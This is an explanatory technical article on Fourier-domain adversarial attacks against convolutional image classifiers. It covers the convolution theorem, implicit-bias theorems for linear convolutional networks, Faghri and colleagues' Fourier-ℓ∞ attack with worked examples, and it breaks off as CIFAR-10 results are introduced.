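# Fourier-domain adversarial attacks and what they show about the frequency bias of convolutional networks

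## Images as sums of waves, and how classifiers are attacked

A Fourier-domain adversarial attack is a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The attacker designs the change as a pattern of waves instead of pixel by pixel. An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Researchers use these attacks to find out which patterns in an image, coarse or fine, a trained network's answer depends on. Convolutional networks, which were behind most of the progress in image recognition during the 2010s, get the most attention. For a simplified version of these networks, there are theorems that describe, in terms of waves, what training produces.

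### Pixels and frequencies

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so it is a vector with 3,072 entries. ImageNet, the other collection widely used in this field, has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

The same numbers have a second description. Each colour channel is a weighted sum of sinusoidal patterns (Fourier basis functions), every one with a single frequency and a single orientation, like corrugated iron seen from above. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) computes the weights. For a channel x with H rows and W columns it is

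X(k₁, k₂) = (1/√(HW)) · Σ x(n₁, n₂) · exp(−2πi(k₁n₁/H + k₂n₂/W)),

where the sum runs over all pixels. The pair (k₁, k₂) counts how many full cycles the wave completes down and across the image. Each coefficient X(k₁, k₂) is a complex number: its magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its angle, the phase, gives the position of the crests. In practice one transforms every row and then every column of the result, as MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 2* (2025), a lecture in signal processing, lays out. The lecture also has a good demonstration that phase matters. Combine the magnitudes from a photograph of a mandrill with the phases from a photograph of a boat, and people still recognise the boat.

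The coefficient at (0, 0) is the average brightness, up to a constant. The low frequencies near it represent gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top. High frequencies represent changes from one pixel to the next, such as sharp edges, fine texture and sensor noise. On a 32-pixel grid, the fastest wave completes 16 cycles and alternates between light and dark at every pixel. Indices 17 to 31 correspond to waves with negative indices, which are slower.

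Natural images have most of their strength in the low frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) confirmed this by averaging the spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation images. High frequencies can also help tell classes apart. When the researchers trained and tested ImageNet models on images containing only the highest frequencies, the models still reached 50% accuracy using detail that people can hardly make out. When only the lowest frequencies were left and the images looked like blobs of colour, accuracy stayed above 30%.

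Because pixel values are real numbers, the coefficient at (−k₁, −k₂) is the complex conjugate of the one at (k₁, k₂). An attacker who changes one coefficient therefore has to change the other to match, or the inverse transform will return pixels with an imaginary part. This is why a single real wave normally occupies two coefficients.

The factor 1/√(HW) makes the transform unitary. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe the unitary transform as a change of basis that only rotates and reflects the original coordinates. These operations preserve length, so the ℓ2 norm of an image (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is the same whether computed from pixels or from Fourier coefficients.

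Some attacks use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a close relative of the DFT that also underlies JPEG compression. The DCT builds an image from cosines only, and its coefficients are real, so an attack can change one without also changing a mirror partner. In effect, it applies a DFT to the image extended by its own mirror reflection. This avoids the artificial jump that the DFT creates where the image's right edge meets its left, and it concentrates natural images in even fewer low-frequency coefficients. With suitable scaling, the DCT also preserves the ℓ2 norm.

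### What a convolution does to a wave

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, over the image and records a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. At the border, part of the filter extends past the image, so the layer needs a rule for the missing pixels. Wrap-around padding takes them from the opposite edge.

Four pixels in a row are enough to show what happens. Take the signal (8, 2, 0, 2) and a filter that replaces each pixel by half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. With wrap-around, the left neighbour of the first pixel is the last one. The output is (5, 3, 1, 3), a smoother signal. In Fourier coefficients the same operation looks like this:

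| Frequency (cycles per four pixels) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (same as −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input coefficient | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Multiplier | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Output coefficient | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The filter multiplies each coefficient by its own number, without mixing frequencies. Fleet and Jepson derive the response ½(1 + cos ω) for this filter. Evaluating this response at ω = 0, π/2, π and 3π/2 gives the multipliers.

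This is the convolution theorem, and the reason for it is short. Shifting a wave sideways by m pixels changes only its phase: on a signal of D pixels, it multiplies coefficient k by exp(−2πikm/D). A convolution is a sum of shifted copies of the input, each with a weight w(m). So coefficient k of the output equals coefficient k of the input times Σ w(m)·exp(−2πikm/D), which is the filter's own Fourier coefficient up to a constant. (Strictly, the layers in neural networks compute a cross-correlation, which skips the flipping of the filter in the textbook definition. That conjugates the multiplier and leaves its magnitude alone.)

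When several such layers are stacked with no nonlinear function between them, their multipliers at each frequency multiply together. With a final weighted sum on top, the whole stack reduces to one weight vector, the network's end-to-end weights. Practical networks do apply a nonlinear function between layers, most often the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so mixes frequencies. They also use filters of bounded width, typically 3 × 3, whereas the theory mostly concerns full-width filters, which are as large as the image.

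Most networks shrink the image as it passes through them. A layer with stride 2 evaluates its filter only at every second position, and a pooling layer replaces each small block of values with its maximum or average. Both sample the signal on a coarser grid, which can fold high frequencies onto low ones (aliasing). A fully connected layer, usually the last, has a separate weight for each pair of input and output, regardless of which pixels are neighbours. For example, a small digit classifier in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by 2 × 2 max-pooling, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units.

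### Perturbations and budgets

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image x could make a deep network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. It is a vector δ, with a norm within a budget ε, for which the network gives x + δ a different label from x.

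The changes an attacker may make to an image depend on which norm is used to limit them. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is their ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. Suppose an attacker alters all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ∞ norm is 8, the ℓ2 norm about 443, and the ℓ1 norm 24,576. Altering one value by 200 gives 200 in all three norms. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 therefore allows only the first change, while an ℓ1 limit of 200 allows only the second.

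Applying these norms to the Fourier coefficients of δ gives the Fourier-ℓp norms. The ℓ2 norm stays the same, but the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms can change greatly, because a change to one pixel spreads evenly over all frequencies, while a wave covering the whole image has only two nonzero coefficients.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain why such small changes work. The classifier computes a score w·x and takes the label from its sign. If no pixel may change by more than ε (an ℓ∞ budget), the perturbation that changes the score most is ε·sign(w). It shifts the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, which is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm and so gives the largest shift the budget allows. If w has n entries of average magnitude m, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays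 the same. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size is far weaker because its effects on the score cancel on average.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that even untrained convolutional networks, with random weights, have adversarial perturbations of ℓ2 length around ‖x‖/√d, where x is the input image and d is its dimension, and that a single gradient step finds one with probability at least 0.95. For d = 3,072, that length is roughly 2% of the length of the image, times a constant. The proof requires a fixed depth, layers that narrow from one to the next, and a smooth activation function, so it does not cover ReLU. Its main step uses the convolution theorem: a convolutional layer acts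 on each frequency separately, so one can bound its effect one frequency at a time. Since untrained networks also have small adversarial perturbations, finding one in a trained network is much weaker evidence about what the network has learned than comparing which patterns succeed and which fail at the same size.

### Finding a perturbation, and training against it

For a deep network there is no closed formula for the worst perturbation, so attackers climb the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats

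xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here L is the loss of a network with parameters θ on the image and its true label y, α is a step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest point inside the budget. For ℓ∞, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, which suggests that the attack seldom misses a much better solution that gradients could have reached. The same method gives a Fourier attack if the constraint set is defined on Fourier coefficients.

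PGD requires gradients, hence full knowledge of the network; this is white-box access. With black-box access the attacker has no look inside and can, for instance, craft the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. The difference is large. Seven-step PGD cut the accuracy of one hardened CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 50.0% with white-box access, to 64.2% when the attackers worked from an independently trained copy, and only to 86.0% when they worked from a copy with ordinary training. (These are figures from 2017, useful for the gaps between them and not as a record of the best defence.)

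An attacker can also use the same perturbation on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one fixed vector v that changes the predicted label of most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images. Whenever v fails on one, it adds the smallest change that carries that image across the decision boundary, then projects v back into the budget. They built v from 10,000 training images with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 out of 255. Across six convolutional networks, it changed the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images (the fool ratio). A perturbation computed for one of the networks, VGG-19, fooled each of the other five on more than 53% of images. So networks with quite different architectures share some of the directions in which a small change fools them, and any explanation of those directions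 has to account for this overlap.

The main defence is adversarial training, which at each step perturbs the training images to raise the loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Formally, it chooses θ to minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget. In 2014 experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training reduced a digit classifier's error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, from 95.2% to 87.3% for the CIFAR-10 network above, and it takes a good deal of computing because every update includes an attack.

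### Many classifiers fit the same data

Modern networks have far more parameters than training images, so many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. The tendency of an architecture and training procedure to arrive at some of these solutions rather than others is called implicit bias.

Two training points are enough to see it. Let (2, 1) have label +1 and (−2, −1) label −1, and consider linear classifiers through the origin that start from zero weights. The negative gradient of the loss always points along (2, 1). Gradient descent follows it and ends up with weights in the direction (2, 1). Coordinate descent, which updates only the weight with the largest gradient, moves the first weight forever and ends at (1, 0). Sign gradient descent moves both weights equally and ends at (1, 1). All three classifiers label both points correctly. They differ in their margins, meaning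 the distance from the nearest training point to the decision boundary, which is also the budget an attacker needs to reach it:

| Training procedure | Direction of weights | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |

Each procedure's classifier has the largest margin in exactly one norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) showed that this holds for every linearly separable dataset: gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the classifier most robust to ℓ2 perturbations, coordinate descent to the one most robust to ℓ∞, and sign gradient descent to the one most robust to ℓ1. This robustness results from the choice of optimiser, not from an explicit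 robustness objective.

Architecture has the same kind of effect. A linear fully connected network and a linear convolutional network with full-width filters can both represent all linear classifiers, and only those. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that gradient descent nonetheless leads them to different classifiers, and that the convolutional network's end-to-end weights tend to use few frequencies. If bias determines margins, such a network should be easy to fool with some waves and hard with others.

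The theorem assumes linear layers, full-width filters, wrap-around padding and data that a linear classifier can separate. Networks that classify photographs have ReLUs, 3 × 3 filters and strides, so they may not fail where the theory of linear convolutional networks predicts.

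## What the theory of linear convolutional networks predicts

### The theorem and its conditions

Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem covers a linear network with L layers, made up of L − 1 convolutions with one full-width filter each and a final weighted sum. For an input x, the network outputs a single score w·x, where w is the end-to-end weight vector. The training points x₁, …, xₙ have labels yᵢ of +1 or −1 and are linearly separable, meaning that some w makes yᵢ(w·xᵢ) positive for every i.

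Training minimises the exponential loss, the sum of exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ)) over the training points. Once w classifies every point correctly, doubling w lowers the loss further, so no finite w is best. The weights grow without limit, and what matters is the direction in which they grow. According to the theorem, gradient descent ends up in the direction of a stationary point of this problem:

minimise (Σₖ |F(w)ₖ|^p)^(1/p), with p = 2/L, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

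Here F(w) is the DFT of w. With two layers, p is 1 and the penalty is the Fourier-ℓ1 norm. The problem is then convex, so a stationary point is a global minimum. p is ⅔ with three layers and ½ with four, and a smaller p favours sparse vectors more strongly. But when p is below 1 the problem is not convex, and the theorem guarantees only a first-order stationary point, where no small step within the constraints lowers the penalty to first order.

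A fully connected linear network of any depth, trained on the same data with the same loss, converges to the w with the smallest ℓ2 norm, as a plain linear classifier does.

The proof assumes that the loss goes to zero during training, that the weights settle in a direction that separates the data, that the gradient of the loss with respect to w also settles in a direction, and that the phase of each Fourier coefficient settles. Nobody can check these assumptions before training. In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) replaced the assumptions about the loss and the weights with the condition that, at every frequency, the last layer starts with a smaller coefficient than each earlier layer. Starting the last layer at zero and the others at random satisfies this condition with probability 1. The conference version of their paper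 also dropped the assumption about the gradient, but they later found an error in that step and restored the assumption.

Gunasekar and colleagues prove the theorem for one-dimensional signals but note that it extends directly to images, and they expect similar behaviour with zero padding and with the logistic loss common in practice. The theorem also assumes a single output, which is a more serious restriction because a classifier for ten classes has ten outputs. Extra outputs change the bias even in two-layer fully connected networks, and their paper leaves the convolutional case open.

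### Why convolution leads to few frequencies

For all these networks, gradient descent is biased towards small parameters. The parameters converge in direction to a stationary point of the sum of squared parameters, subject to the constraint that every training point has a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The smallest sum that can produce a given w depends on the architecture.

In a convolutional network, the convolution theorem makes each Fourier coefficient of w a product of L numbers, one from each layer. For a product of magnitude b, the sum of the factors' squared magnitudes is smallest when each factor has magnitude b^(1/L), which gives L·b^(2/L). Adding these minimums over all frequencies gives the penalty in the theorem, up to a monotone rescaling. For a w with a single nonzero Fourier coefficient, equal to 1, the total is 2 with two layers and 4 with four. For a w of the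 same Euclidean norm with four nonzero coefficients of ½, it is 4 with two layers and about 11.3 with four.

A fully connected network can represent w using a single hidden unit in each layer. The smallest possible sum of squared weights is then L·‖w‖₂^(2/L), which depends on w only through its ℓ2 norm. A larger norm gives a larger sum at any depth, so these networks keep the same ℓ2 bias however many layers they have.

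This account in terms of small parameters is incomplete, because training does not always minimize the sum of squares. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) proved that fully connected linear networks reach the global minimum, but they constructed cases for other architectures in which the limit is not even a local minimum. Some of their positive results hold for networks without shared weights but fail when weights are shared, as they are in a convolution. Gunasekar and colleagues had avoided this problem by proving the Fourier result for w directly.

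### From a small Fourier norm to robustness

Faghri and colleagues combined the two-layer case with an older fact from robust optimisation. For linear classifiers on separable data, the weights with the smallest norm are also the ones that tolerate the largest perturbation, if one measures the perturbation in the dual norm. In the Fourier domain the argument goes as follows:

1. An attacker adds δ to a training point x, which changes the score by w·δ. Because the DFT is unitary, this equals the inner product of F(w) and F(δ).
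2. Suppose no Fourier coefficient of δ may exceed ε in magnitude. The attacker does the most damage by giving every coefficient magnitude ε and the phase that pushes the score towards the wrong label. (The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack on deep networks repeats this step.) The score then moves by ε·Σₖ|F(w)ₖ|, or ε times the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of w.
3. Rescale w so that the training point nearest the boundary has a score of magnitude 1. The attacker reaches the boundary when ε equals 1/‖F(w)‖₁.
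4. The w with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm therefore has the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ margin. By the theorem, this is the w that a two-layer linear convolutional network reaches.

So natural training alone makes this network "maximally robust" to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, meaning that no other linear classifier has a larger margin against them on the same data. That margin can still be small if the classes lie close together. The result also covers only the training points, not new images.

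A perturbation that fools the network on a training point must have at least one Fourier coefficient as large as the margin. Faghri and colleagues suggest that changing just a few pixels achieves this, but altering one pixel by c gives every Fourier coefficient a magnitude of only c/√d, where d is the number of pixels. On a 32 × 32 grid, a one-pixel attack must therefore change the pixel by at least 32 times the margin.

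### A four-pixel example

Let x = (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) be the only training point, with label +1. Its Fourier coefficients happen to be 1, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓ as well. Consider two classifiers:

- w_a = (1, 0, 0, 0) uses only the first pixel, and all four of its Fourier coefficients are ½.
- w_b = (½, ½, ½, ½) uses all pixels equally, and its only nonzero Fourier coefficient is a 1 at frequency 0.

Both weight vectors give x a score of 1 and have an ℓ2 norm of 1. The budget an attacker needs is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. The last column is for w_c = (¾, ¼, ¼, ¼), the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that also give x a score of 1.

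| Norm limiting the attacker | Dual norm | Budget for w_a | Budget for w_b | Budget for w_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | Fourier-ℓ1 | ½ | 1 | ⅔ |
| Fourier-ℓ1 | Fourier-ℓ∞ | 2 | 1 | 1⅓ |
| Pixel ℓ∞ | Pixel ℓ1 | 1 | ½ | ⅔ |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |

A two-layer linear convolutional network trained on x ends up in the direction of w_b. The largest Fourier coefficient of x is at frequency 0, so putting all the weight there gives a score of 1 with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm. A fully connected linear network ends up in the direction of w_c. The convolutional network is therefore harder to fool than the fully connected one under a Fourier-ℓ∞ limit, but easier to fool under the other three limits.

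Under a Fourier-ℓ∞ limit, the attacker may change all four coefficients, but only the one at frequency 0 affects the score of w_b. Reaching the boundary requires changing that coefficient by 1, which darkens every pixel by ½. All four coefficients affect the score of w_a, so changing each by ½ is enough. A Fourier-ℓ1 limit caps the total change across coefficients, and w_b is then easier to attack because it is concentrated at one frequency. A total change of 1, all at frequency 0, reaches the boundary for w_b, whereas w_a requires 2. Adding a wave at another frequency, such as (−c, c, −c, c), leaves the score of w_b at 1 for any c, while c = 1 is enough to bring the score of w_a to zero.

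As with the choice of optimiser, greater robustness in one norm means less robustness in another. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) reports that adversarially trained models can also be less robust on new data when the implicit bias of the optimiser or the architecture does not suit the norm of the attack.

### Why the guarantee stops at two layers

With more than two layers, the exponent p is below 1, so the penalty is not a norm. For example, when p = ½, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum has size 4, which violates the triangle inequality. But an attacker's budget always depends on a true norm of w, so the weights with the smallest penalty may not have the largest margin.

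For instance, suppose two weight vectors both have a lowest training score of 1. The first has Fourier coefficients of 0.6 at frequencies 0 and 2, and the second has a single coefficient of 1.3 at frequency 0. The four-layer penalty is 2.4 for the first and 1.3 for the second, so it favours the single frequency. But the first has a smaller Fourier-ℓ1 norm, 1.2 against 1.3, and therefore a larger Fourier-ℓ∞ margin, about 0.83 against 0.77.

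A deeper network may also fail to reach the smallest penalty. In the earlier example, the classifier w = (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5) gives x a score of 1 and has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient of 3, at frequency 2. Its Fourier-ℓ∞ budget is only ⅓, lower than that of any classifier in the table. With two layers, shifting a little weight to frequency 0 would lower the penalty, so training can't end at this w. With three or more layers, the penalty on a new coefficient of size t grows like t^p, which is infinitely steep at zero, so every small shift raises the penalty and the theorem allows training to end there.

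*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) studies diagonal networks, in which each layer multiplies every input coordinate by its own weight. A full-width linear convolutional network has this structure in Fourier coordinates. In one of the paper's simulations of a three-layer network, training from small initial weights converged to a local minimum.

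### How close training gets to the limit

Faghri and colleagues tested the two-layer result on synthetic data. They drew n points from a normal distribution in d = 100 dimensions and labelled them with a random linear classifier. They varied n from 100 down to three (d/n from 1 to 32) and ran each setting with three random seeds. For comparison, they used a convex solver to find the largest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ margin. Training with an explicit penalty on the Fourier-ℓ1 norm gave robustness similar to that of the solver's solution. The two-layer linear convolutional network, trained for at most 10,000 steps, approached the optimum slowly and ended slightly short of it.

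Faghri (2022) investigated this gap in the doctoral thesis *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*. Higher numerical precision didn't help, and tests of the convolution code found no errors. The size of the gap depended on the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights, and the gap appeared to result from finite training time. Tuning the initial scale closed the gap in problems with d = 2, but a good scale was harder to find at d = 100. Faghri leaves open the possibility that the original theorem is missing a condition.

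The analysis by Moroshko and colleagues suggests that convergence should be slow. From large initial weights, a diagonal network first moves towards the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin and only later towards a sparse one. The change begins when the logarithm of 1/loss is on the order of α^L, where α is the initial scale and L is the number of layers. In a two-layer example with three data points in three dimensions and α = 1, approaching the sparse limit required a loss of about 10^−434. With α = 100, just leaving the ℓ2 solution required a loss of about 10^−8700. Smaller initial weights and more layers make the sparse limit easier to reach, although training starts slowly when the weights are very small.

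No practical training run comes close to such losses. Yun and colleagues trained two-layer networks, including convolutional ones, on two data points with two pixels each. After two million steps, the loss had fallen to about 10^−5, and the direction of w still depended considerably on the initial weights, although in theory it shouldn't. A real network may therefore end up somewhere between the ℓ2 solution and the Fourier-sparse one, even if the theorem's other conditions hold.

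More recent work shows that the bias also depends on other factors. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) covers networks with more than two layers and steps of finite size, and shows that the step size and the whole path of training act like a change in the initial weights. The optimiser matters too, because the theorem is about plain gradient descent, while many practical networks use Adam, which adapts the step for each parameter. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reviews earlier results, including a proof that Adam is also biased towards a large ℓ2 margin in a broad class of networks, and a case where its bias depends on how the data are split into batches.

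### Predictions for image classifiers

A nonlinear network has no single weight vector, so researchers use the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to the pixels, in place of w. If the linear theory carries over, then:

1. The input gradients of a convolutional network should be sparse in the Fourier domain, with fewer large coefficients than those of a fully connected network trained on the same images. More depth should make them sparser.
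2. Fooling the convolutional network should take a larger Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation than fooling the fully connected one. The proof of this covers two layers only.
3. Sensitivity should be concentrated in few frequencies. A small wave at one of them should fool the network on many images, while waves of the same size at most other frequencies should do little.

The amount of data is another reason for caution, besides ReLUs and small filters. With n training points, the two-layer problem always has a solution that uses at most n frequencies (counting a wave and its mirror partner as one). In the synthetic test with three points, this solution uses at most 3 of the 51 available frequencies. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and at most 1,024 frequencies per colour channel, so the bound would not force any sparsity there, even if a linear classifier could separate the classes. The theorem gives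 some reason to expect sparse gradients in a network trained on CIFAR-10 but doesn't guarantee them, so finding them would be an empirical result.

The theory also doesn't favor low or high frequencies, as Faghri and colleagues point out about their own result. The penalty applies the same function to every coefficient, so the frequencies the network relies on depend only on the data. In the four-pixel example, the network relies on frequency 0 because x is strongest there. Flipping the signs of the second and fourth pixels changes x to (1, −⅓, ⅓, −⅓) and moves the largest coefficient to frequency 2, the fastest wave on this grid, so the trained network relies only on that wave.

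A frequency can help separate two classes if it differs consistently between them, even if it is weak. Natural images are strongest at low frequencies, but this does not by itself imply a bias towards them, because a frequency that is equally strong in both classes does not help tell them apart. If real convolutional networks depend mostly on low or mostly on high frequencies, the reason must lie in the images or in something the theorem leaves out, such as small filters, downsampling or the nonlinear functions between layers.

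## The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack and its results on deep networks

In theory, natural training gives a two-layer linear convolutional network the largest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ margin on its training data. To test deep networks, Faghri and colleagues designed an attack that looks for the worst perturbation within a Fourier-ℓ∞ budget, and ran it on CIFAR-10 classifiers in 2021. Researchers usually design attacks to fool existing models, but here, as Faghri notes, the theory describes the perturbations that a model should resist best.

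### How the attack works

The attack is a form of PGD with a different step and a different projection. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Take the DFT of g, which gives a complex coefficient Gₖ for each frequency k.
3. Replace Gₖ by ε·Gₖ/|Gₖ|. This keeps the phase and sets the magnitude to ε.
4. Transform back to pixels and add the result to the image.
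5. Project. Wherever a Fourier coefficient of the total perturbation so far has a magnitude above ε, scale it down to ε and keep its phase.

The published pseudocode ends at step 4, and the projection is in the appendix. The attack needs the projection because several steps of size ε can add up to more than the limit. The limit applies to each coefficient separately, so the projection can find the nearest permitted perturbation one coefficient at a time.

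Step 3 is the steepest way to raise the loss, for the same reason as with a linear classifier, with g in place of w. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about g·δ. Frequency k contributes at most ε·|Gₖ| to g·δ, when its coefficient in δ has magnitude ε and the same phase as Gₖ. Step 3 sets every coefficient this way, so g·δ reaches ε·Σₖ|Gₖ|, the most the budget allows. A single step gives the exact worst case on a linear classifier, but a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the attack takes many steps.

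The result must be a real-valued image. Since g is real, its coefficients at k and −k are complex conjugates with equal magnitudes. Dividing both by that magnitude leaves them conjugate, so the inverse transform returns real pixels, apart from tiny imaginary rounding errors that the attack discards. The average-brightness coefficient is its own conjugate and therefore real, so step 3 turns it into +ε or −ε, just as the sign step of ordinary PGD does to a pixel.

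For example, let the gradient on four pixels be (5, −4, −1, 4) and let ε be 1:

| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (same as −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient coefficient | 2 | 3 + 4i | 2 | 3 − 4i |
| Perturbation coefficient | 1 | 0.6 + 0.8i | 1 | 0.6 − 0.8i |

In pixel space, the perturbation is (1.6, −0.8, 0.4, 0.8), and to first order it raises the loss by 2 + 5 + 2 + 5 = 14. The third pixel goes up even though raising it lowers the loss, because the budget limits the amplitude of each frequency rather than the change to each pixel. The gradient is 2.5 times as strong at frequency 1 as at frequency 0, but the perturbation is equally strong at both. A Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation has a flat spectrum by construction, so one has to look at the gradient instead to find out which frequencies a network depends on.

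The perturbations that Faghri and colleagues computed for deep networks have magnitude ε at almost every frequency. In pixel space, they are concentrated around details of the pictured object, whereas ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations look like noise. Phase may explain this concentration, because it determines where in the image a pattern appears. If the gradient is strongest around the object, a perturbation with the same phases will tend to be strong there too.

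The same reasoning gives the best step for other Fourier-ℓp budgets. Under a Fourier-ℓ2 limit, it is the ordinary ℓ2 step. Under a Fourier-ℓ1 limit, it splits the whole budget between the frequency with the largest |Gₖ| and its mirror partner, so the perturbation is a single wave.

### A separate budget for each frequency

An attacker can replace the single ε with a matrix of budgets, one εₖ for each frequency. Step 3 then sets each magnitude to εₖ, and step 5 uses εₖ as the limit. Setting εₖ to zero outside a chosen band confines the perturbation to that band. Both frequencies in a mirror pair need the same budget, or the pixel values will not be real numbers. Faghri also suggests choosing the matrix so that the perturbation resembles a natural corruption such as blur.

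The guarantee for linear convolutional networks does not hold for attacks confined to a single frequency band. In the earlier four-pixel example, w_b had the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ margin, and its only nonzero coefficient was a 1 at frequency 0. An attacker confined to that frequency needs a budget of 1 against w_b but 2 against w_a, whose coefficient there is ½. At frequency 2, the attacker needs a budget of 2 against w_a and cannot fool w_b with any budget. So a network can have the best possible margin against the full attack and still be easier to fool than another network when the attack is confined to one band.

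### What a budget of 8/255 permits

Faghri and colleagues used ε = 8/255 for their main comparison, the usual pixel ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10. With a unitary DFT, the Fourier-ℓ∞ and pixel ℓ∞ limits allow the same maximum ℓ2 norm, ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values. A perturbation reaches this maximum under the Fourier limit if it has magnitude ε at every frequency, and under the pixel limit if it changes every pixel value by exactly ε. In both cases the root-mean-square pixel change is ε.

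The limits allow very different changes for individual patterns. The table gives the largest change each limit allows in one colour channel of a 32 × 32 image, on the 0–255 scale and ignoring clipping at black and white.

| Pattern | Fourier-ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | Pixel ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a single pixel | 256 | 8 |
| Equal shift of all pixels | 0.25 | 8 |
| Single wave across the image (amplitude) | 0.5 | 8 |

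As in the linear case, the Fourier limit allows a single pixel to change by 32ε. At ε = 8/255, this is about 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn a black pixel white. A wave of amplitude A has two Fourier coefficients of magnitude 16A, so its amplitude can be at most ε/16, which is half a grey level at the same ε. An amplitude of 8 grey levels would require ε = 128/255. A test at ε = 8/255 therefore shows almost nothing about whether a single wave can fool a network.

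At the same ε, a perturbation limited to a fraction q of the d Fourier coefficients has a maximum ℓ2 norm of ε√(qd), compared with ε√d for the full spectrum. Matching the full-spectrum norm therefore requires an ε that is larger by a factor of 1/√q, which is 2 for a quarter of the coefficients.

Faghri concludes that high-frequency attacks succeed with smaller perturbations than low-frequency ones. In an illustration with a naturally trained network, a high-frequency attack succeeded at ε = 8/255, but a low-frequency attack failed unless ε was raised to 50/255. Other illustrations use 15/255 for high frequencies and 45/255 for low ones.

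But a square band of frequencies from −2 to 2 in each direction has only 25 of the 1,024 coefficients, so at 50/255 it would hold slightly less energy than the full spectrum at 8/255. Matching energy doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the rise in the loss depends on the sum of |Gₖ| over the band. If a network were equally sensitive at every frequency, the ε needed for a given effect would be inversely proportional to the number of coefficients in the band. A low band from −5 to 5 would have 121 coefficients and the rest of the spectrum 903, so the low-frequency attack would need about 60/255 to have the same effect on this network as the high-frequency attack at 8/255.

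The illustrations are weak evidence about which frequencies networks are sensitive to. The 2021 paper does not give the sizes of the bands. The gap between 8/255 and 50/255 would suggest greater sensitivity at high frequencies if the bands were about equal in size, but greater sensitivity at low frequencies if the low band was very small. *Hold me tight!* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), which Faghri's thesis cites, also seems to conflict with the observation, because it found larger margins at high frequencies than at low ones.

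### Results on CIFAR-10

RobustBench is a public benchmark that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and distributes the trained networks. Faghri and colleagues built their Fourier step into two of these attacks, both versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One increases the cross-entropy loss, and the other increases a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

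The workshop version of the paper, also from 2021, compares five networks at ε = 8/255. Faghri and colleagues report these accuracies on test images:

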